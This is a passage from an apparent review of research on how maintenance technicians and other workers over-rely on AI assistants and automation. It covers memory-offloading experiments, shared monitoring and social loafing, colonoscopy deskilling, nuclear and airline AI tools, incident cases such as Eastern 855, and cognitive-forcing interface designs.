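Setting a reminder takes time, and setting one for every routine action would soon take more time than it saved. An assistant that sets reminders automatically removes this problem, but the effect on the technician's own memory is a more serious one. *Let it go* (2026) distinguishes two possibilities. If offloading is *duplicative*, she keeps the leak check in mind and the reminder is a second copy. If it is *substitutive*, she stops thinking about the check because she expects the tablet to prompt her. She should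 then do worse when the reminder unexpectedly fails than if she had never had one.

A reminder can reduce missed checks even if the technician comes to rely on it completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technician forgets the second leak check in one job in 20 when she has no reminder. With a reminder, she always does the check when it appears, but it fails to appear in one job in 500. Even if she forgot the check every time the reminder failed, she would forget it only 4% as often as before. On these assumptions, the reminder becomes harmful only if it fails in more than one job in 20, the rate at which she forgets without it. But a tablet with a flat battery might lose a whole shift's reminders at once, whereas a person's lapses are more likely to be scattered.

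People may also find it hard to tell how well their aids work. *Between Alarms and Scheduling* (2026) compared groups of people who had to send an email at a set time. They either had an alarm, scheduled the email in advance or had no aid. Both aids made people more confident that the email would go out on time. With a scheduled email, that confidence was trust in the software. The experiment could not establish whether confidence in either aid was justified. Similarly, a technician who feels sure that the leak check will get done may be trusting the tablet without realising it.

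### Records that changed without notice

A technician returning from an interruption may check the assistant's record to see what she has already done. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people notice a false entry in a record they made themselves. Students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a file. They counted backwards for half a minute with the file out of sight, then used it to report the words. The researchers left the file unaltered for three rounds, then secretly added a word to the fourth list.

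In the first experiment, all 72 students wrote down the added word. That count overstates how many believed it, because 19 of them reported zero confidence that they had heard it. The third experiment avoided this problem by asking 120 students to judge each word in turn, with the file still available. They accepted the added word about 78% of the time and genuine words 98% of the time. When the same students later judged words without the file, they accepted only 4% of new ones. Even after the researchers said they might have added a word, fewer than a quarter of the students picked the right one.

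Some students also came to remember the added word. In the later test without the file, students said about half the time that it had been on the list, compared with 70% of the time for words that really had been.

A false "wire fitted" in the assistant's history is an added entry of this kind. A technician who reads it after an interruption might accept it, and an hour later might sincerely tell the inspector that she remembers fitting the wire. Unlike the students, who had nothing to check the file against, she can look at the housing. Fitting a wire also takes longer than typing a word and probably leaves a stronger memory. But Risko and colleagues expect people to be more vulnerable to false entries when more than a minute passes before they consult the record, and a technician who takes over at shift change has no memory of the work. The experiments never removed a word, so they don't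 show whether people would notice if a step disappeared from a list of remaining work.

### Two people watching the same automation

A second person is the traditional safeguard against one person's lapses. Two people who each independently find 80% of problems should together find 96%. But people often put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when the other person seems to be doing well.

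*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an experiment with a simulated chemical plant. Thirty-six people, 35 of them students, spent 48 minutes on three tasks at once. One task was to supervise software that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, and participants could check each diagnosis by opening two readings. Half of them believed that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same software and that only the pair's joint result would count.

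People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Counting diagnoses that either partner checked, pairs averaged 125. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen diagnoses independently, pairs would have averaged about 137. By this rough calculation, loafing removed half of the benefit of the second person. The remaining advantage over one person was not statistically significant, though a larger experiment might have confirmed it. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less.

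The software in that experiment never failed, but Cymek later measured missed failures in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments with similar tasks. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did. The partners had the same screens and software in both conditions, so the missed failures most likely resulted from how much effort people thought the shared task deserved.

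### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student examined. One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot arm called Panda, which they had seen at work and could hear behind a partition, had already inspected the boards and marked the defects in red.

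The robot's marks came from a script and were correct for the first 240 images. In the last 80, the script left five of the 24 defects unmarked.

| Measure | Working alone | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of the five unmarked defects found | 4.23 | 3.30 |
| Share found | 85% | 66% |

The difference is moderately strong evidence. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

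The two groups did not differ on any measure of effort. Both uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11. They gave similar ratings for how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they uncovered, much like the students in the life-support simulation who opened the right readings but couldn't recall them.

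The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result, besides social loafing. By the last 80 images, the students working alone had been finding defects for over an hour, while those working after the robot had not come across a single unmarked one. People who rarely find a target tend to overlook it when it does appear, a well-established effect in baggage screening and mammography. The students working after the robot might therefore have missed more defects even if they were trying just as hard. A comparison with ordinary software, or with another group whose robot made an early mistake, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

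The robot was still useful. If students left its 19 correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 22 of the last 24 defects. Students working alone found about 80% of the defects overall, or roughly 19 in every 24.

### When the first inspector is a person

Two later experiments did not find the same loss. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were making the first or second of two inspections.

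In the first experiment, with 60 participants, second inspectors could not see what the first inspectors had found. Nobody reduced their effort. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%, slightly more than expected from two independent inspectors.

In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague. As with the robot, the marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the session. The last quarter had nine targets but no marks. Second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine and people working alone found 3.21, a difference that could easily be chance. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone. First inspectors may have taken extra care because they knew a colleague would see their marks.

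Cymek also describes earlier experiments in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who could see a reliable colleague's verdicts checked much less and missed more defects, while those who could not see them kept checking. The contrast suggests that competing work makes loafing worse, as the attention explanation would predict. An independent inspector who reads the assistant's completed record before looking at the housing, with two more aircraft waiting, resembles the second checkers who missed more defects. But in those experiments, too, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

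These results give a value for *k*, the chance that a person finds a problem the aid has missed. The earlier model of the filter job used an invented value. If a person working alone finds a share *h* of problems and the aid detects a share *d*, the same number go undiscovered with the aid as without it when (1 − *d*)(1 − *k*) = 1 − *h*. The last column of the table gives this break-even value of *d*.

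| Experiment | Found alone (*h*) | Found after silence (*k*) | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, Skitka and colleagues | 97% | 59% | 93% |
| Circuit boards after a robot, *Lean back or lean in* | 85% | 66% | 55% |
| Simulated mammograms with visible marks, Cymek | 36% | 34% | 3% |

An aid is hardest to justify where people do well without one. Students in the flight task found nearly everything by themselves, so even with an aid that announced 94% of events, they missed about as many problems as they did without it. In the mammogram task, almost any help was useful. Checking that a wire is present on an open housing is probably more like the flight task, and finding a hairline crack in a bracket is probably more like the mammogram task.

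The exact figures are uncertain. If unaided students had found 90% of the flight events instead of 97%, the break-even value would be 75%, not 93%. The researchers also chose which problems the aid would miss, so *k* could be lower for a real assistant, which would raise the break-even value.

### Whether trained inspectors would do the same

The students may have checked less carefully than technicians would. Nothing bad happened if they missed a scratch, they had no licence to lose, and most had learned the task that day. A trained inspector knows where wire tends to be missing and can feel for it with a finger. The laboratory failures were also often easy to find, at least for the unaided groups, and an experienced technician might have spotted them immediately.

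Several other features of the experiments would tend to make over-reliance less common than in real work. Participants knew that researchers were recording them, and people loaf less when they think somebody is evaluating them. Those in the circuit-board study all had a background in human factors, so they may have known more than most workers about the weaknesses of automation. Sessions lasted only an hour or two, so participants had little time to stop expecting failures.

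There is less evidence from professionals, and it doesn't suggest that training eliminates the problem. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. That was a commission error, but it shows that professionals can act against a rule they believe they follow. According to interview studies that Cymek cites, hospital staff who double-check medicine doses may feel less responsible for the result, skip the check when short of time, or defer to a senior colleague. Studies of mammograms read by two radiologists had mixed results. Some found slightly more cancers with a second reader, one found no difference, and another found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

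None of these experiments gives a rate that a maintenance manager could use. In *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek told Robohub that measuring the size of the problem would require tests in real workplaces with skilled workers who routinely share their work with robots.

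## Field trials, surveys and incident reports

Participants in laboratory studies use an assistant for an hour or two, while technicians may use one for years. Few researchers have followed technicians for that long, and nuclear plants and airlines have so far mostly adopted AI tools that search documents rather than guide someone through a job.

### What nuclear plants and airlines are using

In 2026, suppliers offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 US nuclear reactors, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The start-up Atomic Canyon developed one of these tools, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), with industry bodies and launched it in August. Another company, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 US partners. These figures don't show how many maintenance technicians use the tools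 on an ordinary shift.

World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* explains that NIVA began as two search tools. One uses regulations, industry guidance and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other finds records of past nuclear plant events by meaning, even when the keywords don't match. Diablo Canyon in California installed another Atomic Canyon product in 2024 to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM. IEEE Spectrum stresses that the NIVA and Nuclearn models are supervised by people and kept out of plant operations.

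Document search leaves more of the work to the technician than step-by-step guidance does. If she searches for the torque on the filter housing and gets the right page of the manual, she reads the figure from the approved source. If a step-by-step tool displays an instruction to set the wrench to 25, she doesn't need to read the manual, and the tool may also record the step as complete.

When a technician relies too much on an AI search of incident reports, the main risk is that the search misses relevant ones. Suppose she asks whether other plants have had trouble with a certain seal. The tool finds three reports but misses a fourth, whose author called the part a gasket. If she assumes those three are the whole history, she has made a missed-problem error. This is harder to check for than a wrong torque figure, because she would have to search the archive again in a different way.

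The industry also plans to go beyond search. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides from the research institute EPRI, lists troubleshooting as a third use, in which AI helps draft plans for dealing with degraded components. The slides scheduled this module for the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. A tool that drafts a plan for a faulty pump is much closer to a procedure assistant than a search tool is. Atomic Canyon also sells a product that connects to a plant's own procedures and maintenance history. A technician could presumably ask it what to do next, even if nobody had intended it for that.

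Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI’s Potential, Limits For MRO* reports on a panel at a maintenance conference in Orlando. Delta uses AI to predict failures, digest maintenance data and help technicians find information. Its latest success is an agent that assembles warranty claims, a job in which staff had spent about 80% of their time looking for documents. Mistakes in technicians' searches can affect the aircraft, so they are a greater safety concern than mistakes in warranty claims, which cost the airline money. An investor on the panel said that regulators might not yet be comfortable leaving borescope inspections to AI. These inspections use a camera on a thin probe to look inside an engine.

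Aviation Week also quotes Ryan Kee, who oversees maintenance strategy at the regional airline CommuteAir and worries that overuse of AI could leave the industry without people who understand the answers they receive. If the information is wrong, he asked, "how do you know if that's all you've ever been provided?" Bainbridge had the same worry about process operators in 1983. Alice Belcher of Delta, one of the panellists, said that AI only helps the airline's staff find information faster.

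Both may be right, because they seem to have different users in mind. An experienced technician loses little by finding the right page in ten seconds, but a beginner who gets the answer without the page may never learn what a plausible answer looks like. Neither offered data, and the airlines' examples cover time saved, not how often anyone checked what the AI had found.

### AI flags in an aircraft maintenance log

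The closest thing to a field trial of AI help in aircraft maintenance is *Quantifying Safety-II in Aviation Maintenance* (Dela Peña, 2026), a three-phase study of electronic log entries at one site. For the first 2 to 4 weeks, software only measured how staff wrote their entries. For the next 8 to 12 weeks, it flagged vague or incomplete entries, and staff could ignore the flags. In the last 8 to 12 weeks, the form also prompted staff to acknowledge entries and confirm that they had read instructions back.

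The software was a fairly simple text classifier, not a conversational assistant. It flagged one entry, "Checked actuator – appears OK, follow up next shift", which didn't identify the actuator or explain what the next shift should look for. The technician who took over the job then added the component, the condition and what should trigger another check.

The main result is a set of rate ratios for sign-off errors. A ratio of 0.7 means that errors fell to 70% of the level expected from the earlier trend. The new weekly trend after a change is the old trend multiplied by the ratio for the change, so 1.083 × 0.913 gives 0.989, a fall of 1.1% a week.

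| Measure | Rate ratio | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly trend before the flags | 1.083 | Errors rising by 8.3% a week |
| Immediate change when the flags began | 0.699 | A drop of 30% |
| Change in trend after the flags | 0.913 | Errors falling by 1.1% a week |
| Immediate change when the prompts began | 0.723 | A further drop of 28% |
| Change in trend after the prompts | 1.014 | Errors rising by 0.3% a week |

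The two immediate drops together would halve the error rate. That is a very large effect for flags and tick-boxes, and parts of the analysis don't support it well. Dela Peña writes that the prompts brought the larger drop and that errors kept falling afterwards, but the ratios show that the prompts brought the slightly smaller drop and that the trend afterwards was practically flat.

The short baseline is a more serious problem. The estimate that errors were rising by 8.3% a week, which would double them in about nine weeks, comes from at most four weeks of data, although the study's plan called for at least 12 time points before each change. If the last baseline weeks happened to be unusually bad, errors would probably have fallen without any flags. Dela Peña acknowledges that this effect, called regression to the mean, and other initiatives at the site could have contributed to the fall.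 A second group working without flags over the same months would have helped to rule out both explanations, but the study had none.

Staff also had half an hour of training, and the flags reminded them that software was reading what they wrote. Either could have made them more careful. Dela Peña argues against a general effect on attention because the log entries improved as the error rate fell, and a statistical analysis attributed much of the drop in errors to the better entries. But more careful technicians would probably write clearer entries and make fewer errors, so a general effect on attention would produce much the same data.

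Some details of the paper further reduce my confidence in its result. It gives no confidence intervals for the rate ratios. It describes the site as a repair facility "or" a training laboratory, and reports a value of about 1.5 for an indicator that cannot exceed 1. One of its robustness checks compares 23 periods of good logging with a single period of poor logging. The test of whether the method would work on another shift used artificially altered data. I would treat the result as a reason to run a better trial, not as an estimate of what such flags can achieve.

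Even if the whole effect is real, it isn't evidence about over-reliance, because the software checked only the wording of entries. On the filter job, it might flag "wire done, looks OK" and accept "housing lock-wired, step 4 complete" whether or not there was any wire. Technicians could learn to write entries that pass. A request for a more specific entry might also send someone back to the aircraft to look, which would be a benefit, but Dela Peña did not record whether anyone went.

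### Procedures on handheld devices at working nuclear plants

Idaho National Laboratory moved its computer-based procedures from training rooms to working plants in 2014. *The Next Step in Deployment of Computer Based Procedures For Field Workers* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Bly, 2015) describes a pilot at Duke Energy's Catawba plant, where operators test one of three backup air compressors every week. The researchers chose this task because it was frequent and low-risk but complicated enough to test most of the software. They expected 18 operators to take part over nine weeks, but only three did.

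The plant's managers let those three use the device only alongside the paper procedure, because the device and its software were not part of the plant's licensing basis. One operator therefore ran the test from paper while a colleague followed on the device and pretended to carry out the steps.

All three operators preferred the device to paper, rated its usability 9.67 out of 10 on average, and said it had not led them into any errors. Self-reports can't confirm the lack of errors, because an operator who accepts a wrong display without noticing won't know to report it. The operators also only pretended to open valves, so they could not have actually opened the wrong one.

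The pilot produced one informative event, during a test in which the plant failed to give an expected automatic response and the operators had to work the equipment by hand. With the paper procedure, this meant flipping back and forth between parts of the document. The operator with the device said it presented all the necessary steps in order. This could be valuable because people easily lose their place in a procedure when something unexpected happens. However, the evidence is one operator's comment on one occasion.

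The week before the pilot, five staff members walked through the job at the compressors. They found that the warning for scanning the wrong component was too weak, and that bright sunlight made it hard to tell the current step from later ones, which an indoor test might have missed. The researchers fixed both problems but had no solution for the device breaking mid-job. During the pilot, a colleague with a paper copy served as the backup. Without that backup, a technician would have to work out from memory and from the equipment how far she had got, which would be harder if she had relied on the device to keep her place.

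Two more trials followed, one with a maintenance work order for a ventilation system and one at Diablo Canyon in 2015. In their report on the Diablo Canyon trial, Oxstrand and colleagues focus on operators' experience and conclude that the system is easy to use. They also report that the digital procedure, which had been slower than paper in earlier laboratory experiments, took the same time as paper in a third laboratory study with an improved design.

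The researchers knew complacency was a risk and wrote that automated aids could reduce field workers' engagement, but they did not design their field trials to detect these effects. Plants allow unproven tools only where a failure can do no harm, and none would let researchers insert a wrong step into a procedure for live equipment. Workplace trials are therefore good for finding practical problems such as glare, but they show little about what people do when the tool is wrong.

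### How well people check without AI

Measuring any decline in checking requires a realistic baseline. For Dismukes and Berman's *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), a NASA study, observers sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary airline flights and recorded where crews departed from prescribed procedures. They counted 194 deviations in checklist use, about 3.2 per flight. Some pilots skipped items or ran through a list from memory, while others gave the correct response without looking at the switch or gauge it referred to. The observers also recorded lapses in monitoring and in other procedures, and the crews caught fewer than one in five of all these deviations.

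The pilots were trained professionals working in pairs with an observer behind them, so unobserved crews may well do worse. But most of the deviations had no consequences, and the count leaves out items the pilots handled correctly, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate per item. Technicians may also deviate at a different rate from pilots, who run the same few checklists on every flight.

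The study is still relevant to the filter job because the earlier calculations assumed that a technician without an assistant catches 80% of omitted steps. A technician who signs a card without looking will catch none, just as a pilot who answers without looking catches none. If technicians caught only 60% of omitted steps in routine work, the break-even detection rate for an assistant that replaced the technician's check would also fall to 60%.

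### Colonoscopies after doctors had worked with AI

Working with an aid may also affect how well people do without it, and the best field evidence on this comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination.

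The outcome measured was the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found one in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

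A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed that winter. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have been busier. In the colonoscopies that used AI, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also a lower rate than before the clinics introduced it. Either the doctors' own searching had become worse and the AI did not make up for it, or something unrelated had lowered the detection rate both with and without AI.

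Once the centres had the AI, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it, so doctors could not simply keep it for difficult cases. This reduces the concern about patient selection. However, the study lacked a comparison group of similar centres without AI. If detection at such centres had fallen by four points over the same months, for example, only two points of the six-point fall could be attributed to the AI.

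It is also unclear what, if anything, the doctors lost. Three months seems a short time for someone who has done thousands of procedures to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen, much as the students in Skitka's flying task seemed to wait for an announcement. That habit might fade after a few days of unaided work, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. The study did not follow doctors who had stopped using AI altogether, so it can't distinguish between the two.

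Kee's separate concern is that beginners who have always had an assistant may never learn the skill. A before-and-after comparison would not reveal this gap, because they have never worked without one.

The maintenance equivalent of the Polish result is a technician who has to work without the assistant because her tablet has a flat battery or she has moved to a hangar without the system. Her earlier reliance on it may have made her worse at checking without it. Detection in Poland fell by about a fifth in relative terms. If the technician's unaided checks fell by as much, from catching 80% of omissions to catching 63%, the invented filter job would end with 74 undetected omissions in 10,000 unaided jobs, up from 40. This only gives an idea of scale, because the Polish study measured the share of patients with a finding, not the share of omissions caught.

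Whether such a loss matters overall depends on how often she has to work unaided. With the assistant that detects 90% of omissions and a technician who has stopped checking its work, 20 omissions in 10,000 jobs went undetected. If she does a fraction *u* of her jobs without the assistant, the average is:

20(1 − *u*) + 74*u*

This stays below the original 40 as long as *u* is less than about 0.37. An organisation whose tablets fail once a month would hardly notice the loss of skill in its totals. But the unaided jobs would be nearly twice as risky as before, and they may come all at once, during an outage that also causes other disruption.

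### What maintenance staff say about trusting AI

Surveys can reach far more working technicians than trials can. For *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026) surveyed 102 people in aviation maintenance online between June 2025 and February 2026. About 36% were technicians and 33% were maintenance managers. Two-thirds of respondents had more than ten years' experience.

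The middle column of the table shows the percentage of people who answered "neutral" or, on the questions about confidence, "somewhat". Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Trusting or confident | Middle | Not trusting or not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with maintenance tasks | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Confident that AI decides accurately and in time | 21% | 52% | 28% |
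| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Would trust AI to decide without my intervention | 29% | 34% | 36% |
| Would trust AI's decision as much as a human's | 23% | 34% | 43% |

Miller and colleagues find it notable that 72% believe AI can make accurate, timely decisions but only 37% trust it. Much of this contrast comes from how they counted the middle answers, because someone with the same lukewarm opinion throughout could be counted as confident in one result and distrustful in the other. They treated "somewhat confident" as confidence, which accounts for 52 of the 72 points. On the question about letting AI decide alone, they treated "neutral" as a lack of trust and concluded that 70% did not trust it to make decisions, although only 36% had said so.

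The percentages are also uncertain because the sample was small and made up of volunteers. Even a random sample of 102 people would give the 37% figure a margin of error of about nine points either way. Volunteers for a survey on AI may hold stronger views than their colleagues, and only about 37 of the respondents were technicians.

The survey questions were about AI in general. The introduction mentioned engine diagnostics, aircraft inspection, predictive maintenance and maintenance management, so one respondent may have been thinking of vibration analysis and another of a chatbot. Someone could sensibly trust vibration analysis and distrust a chatbot. The survey therefore can't show whether trust is too low, because a technician who had tried only a poor tool would be right to distrust it. Miller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trust is too low and call for more of it.

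When asked how important it was to be able to override AI and stay involved, 64% of respondents answered "extremely" and another 25% "very". They could still over-rely on AI, because people can keep the right to override an aid and rarely use it. Rejc's participants in Graz were free to reject the assistant's wrong instructions, but most followed at least one. Stated trust was also a poor guide to reliance in the experiment by Ranes and colleagues.

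The 29% who would let AI decide alone are a more worrying group, if they mean it. But maintenance rules still require a person to sign for the work, and someone who would not let AI decide could still sign after only a glance at a row of green ticks. An observer in the hangar might then see no difference between two people who gave opposite answers to the survey.

### Seals that everyone assumed were there

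Maintenance staff were signing for work based on assumptions long before they had AI. On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engined Lockheed TriStar, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people aboard. Overnight, mechanics had replaced the chip detectors, magnetic plugs that collect metal particles from the engine oil. They had fitted the new ones without O-rings, the rubber seals that keep the oil in. The crew shut down one engine because of low oil pressure and turned back, and then the other two failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report (1984), the aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the first engine. They landed safely in Miami.

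The work card told the mechanics to fit new seals, and they signed for the step without fitting any, because the chip detectors they normally collected from their supervisor's office came with seals already on them. That night the office had no detectors, so one of the mechanics got some from the stockroom, and nobody looked closely enough to notice that these had no seals.

The mechanics had relied on a colleague's preparation as a technician might rely on an AI assistant. The preparation had been right for a long time, and they could check it with a glance at the part in their hands. This was over-reliance by the definition used for software, with the supply routine as the aid. The signature was meant to record that someone had done the step, but these mechanics had come to treat it as a sign that the step was unnecessary.

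Their final test also missed the fault. They turned the engines briefly with the starter and saw no leaks, because the oil needed longer to escape. The leak test in the hypothetical filter job has the same weakness, since a housing without locking wire passes it.

The case also shows what can happen when failures are not independent. An airliner has several engines because they are very unlikely to fail on the same flight. If each of three engines had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a missing seal, all three would lack one about once in a billion flights. But the same people had worked on all three, with parts from the same source and the same belief about those parts, so if they made a mistake on one engine, they were almost certain to repeat it on the others. A model that misreads one type of seal would create the same dependence across every aircraft it helps to maintain.

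An assistant might have helped, depending on how it checked the work. A tick-box would have added nothing to the signature the mechanics had already given. Scanning the packets would have confirmed that these were the right chip detectors, but not that the seals were fitted. A camera could have detected the missing seals if it had a view of the part before it went into the engine and its designers had included a separate check for the seal.

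### A dose about 38 times too high

In the second case, a maintenance organisation treated the fuel tanks of an Airbus A321, registration G-POWN, with a biocide in early 2020 to kill microbes in the fuel. The manual gave the concentration in parts per million, so an engineer had to calculate the quantity. The engineer miscalculated, and the tanks received about 38 times the recommended amount. On 26 February, both engines malfunctioned as the aircraft took off from Gatwick, and the crew declared an emergency and landed safely. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (2021) found that the biocide had contaminated the units that control fuel flow to the engines.

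The engineer was reportedly unfamiliar with parts per million and looked online for a conversion calculator. The calculator may have worked correctly, since entering the wrong quantities or units would produce a wrong dose even if the tool had no fault. The case therefore may not be an early example of over-reliance on a digital tool, although it looks like one. The investigators criticised the manual, which did not give engineers enough information to calculate the dose reliably.

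Anyone who understood the unit could have roughly checked the amount. At 100 parts per million by weight, ten tonnes of fuel need one kilogram of biocide, which fits in a bottle. Thirty-eight times that is 38 kilograms, which takes a stack of containers, and the difference should prompt a question. But someone who doesn't know what parts per million means has no reason to expect a bottle. Kee's question applies here, because a technician can't easily recognise a wrong answer to a question she doesn't understand. Current language models would handle this conversion easily, which could prevent such mistakes, but if one did get it wrong, an engineer who didn't understand the unit would be the least able to notice.

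The engineers also made a second error, similar to the forced mapping seen in language models. After the treatment, one engine was difficult to start, and they followed a real troubleshooting procedure for a different type of engine. According to the investigators, the correct procedure contained further steps that would probably have kept the aircraft on the ground. To catch the mistake, the engineers would have had to check that the document applied to their aircraft. Checking each step against it would not have helped, because the steps were all there.

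### Why there are no reported AI incidents

No published investigation appears to attribute a maintenance incident to an AI procedure assistant. This is only weak evidence that the assistants are safe, because most of the AI in use at nuclear plants and airlines still searches documents. Step-by-step guidance has therefore had few opportunities to cause an accident.

If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent jobs, the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Ten thousand filter jobs without an incident could therefore still mean a rate of three in 10,000, which would be alarming for an aircraft engine. Nobody seems to have published how many maintenance jobs technicians have done with AI guidance, so we can't calculate even this rough upper limit.

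Most over-reliance would also leave no trace in incident reports. An accident happens only if a technician omits a step, the assistant misses the omission, the technician doesn't notice it either, the inspector passes the work, and the omission matters in flight. Eastern had already had engine shutdowns from missing seals before the same fault nearly brought down Flight 855. Technicians in a hangar could go for years hardly ever looking at the wire without a reportable incident.

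After an incident, investigators may struggle to establish what part an assistant played. They can examine a housing with missing wire and read the signed card, but to recognise over-reliance they would also need to know what the screen showed and whether the technician had looked at anything else. If the software's log contains only "step 4 complete", they can't tell whether the technician tapped the box or the camera filled it in.

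## Interface designs that keep technicians checking

If the software asked the technician what she had seen and logged her answer before displaying its own verdict, investigators could tell a tap from a camera entry. The question might also prevent some incidents by giving her a reason to look at the housing. Designers can also make the assistant require evidence instead of a tick, show where an answer came from, or raise alerts more or less readily. Researchers have tested most of these designs on paid online participants who had little at stake and no equipment in front of them. The results are therefore a better guide to how a design works than to how large its effect would be in a hangar.

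### Deciding before the assistant does

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they accept an aid's answer, for example by withholding it at first so that they can't copy it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of these designs. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained why, but a quarter of the time it was wrong because it failed to recognise that ingredient.

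In one forcing design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked.

| On questions where the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

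Forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors. Across all the questions it made no real difference, with 57% of ingredients right with forcing and 56% without. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those by about five percentage points. That would be a good trade on the filter job, where doubting a correct torque takes half a minute and believing a wrong one could mean losing an engine.

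Participants rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also handled the AI's errors best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. An employer who chose an interface based on technicians' preferences might therefore pick the least protective one.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of having people decide before they see the AI's answer, separately from other measures. The 298 participants played staff in a university support office and used grades and background data to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students. About half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest recorded their own judgement first.

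Deciding first increased over-reliance. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction rose by about 58%, enough to raise a 50% chance of accepting it to 61%. Deciding first also took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8, or roughly ten seconds more per student.

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Spillner and colleagues cite the meal experiment as evidence for deciding first, but the fall from 64% to 48% is pooled across all three forcing designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them. Waiting for the suggestion, or having to ask for it, may have helped as much as answering first.

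The tasks probably matter more. Participants could look at the plate and see the ingredient the AI had overlooked. Those predicting from a table of grades whether a student would drop out had little evidence to defend their first answer when the AI disagreed, and they abandoned it 35% of the time. There were also only two possible answers, so people's own mistakes often matched the AI's. About a third of first answers were wrong, and those that matched a wrong prediction counted as over-reliance although the AI had not caused them. This inflates the rate in both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them. But the AI made only four wrong predictions, so much of the gap could be due to the particular students involved.

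Two other experiments fit the idea that people need something to look at. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes one with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, which is also a forecast. Spillner and colleagues mention veterinary radiologists, who work from images and who agreed with an AI less often when they had decided first. This is only a hint, because they could have agreed less without catching more errors. If the idea is right, deciding first should work fairly well when technicians judge whether there is wire on a housing, and badly when they judge whether a worn bracket will last until the next check.

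Requiring people to answer a question won't keep them checking if they can answer it without looking. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first identified what each step of the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both exercises, and some did neither. Those who looked for assumptions over-relied least and those who considered changes over-relied most, but neither group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants reversed the ranking on accuracy. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

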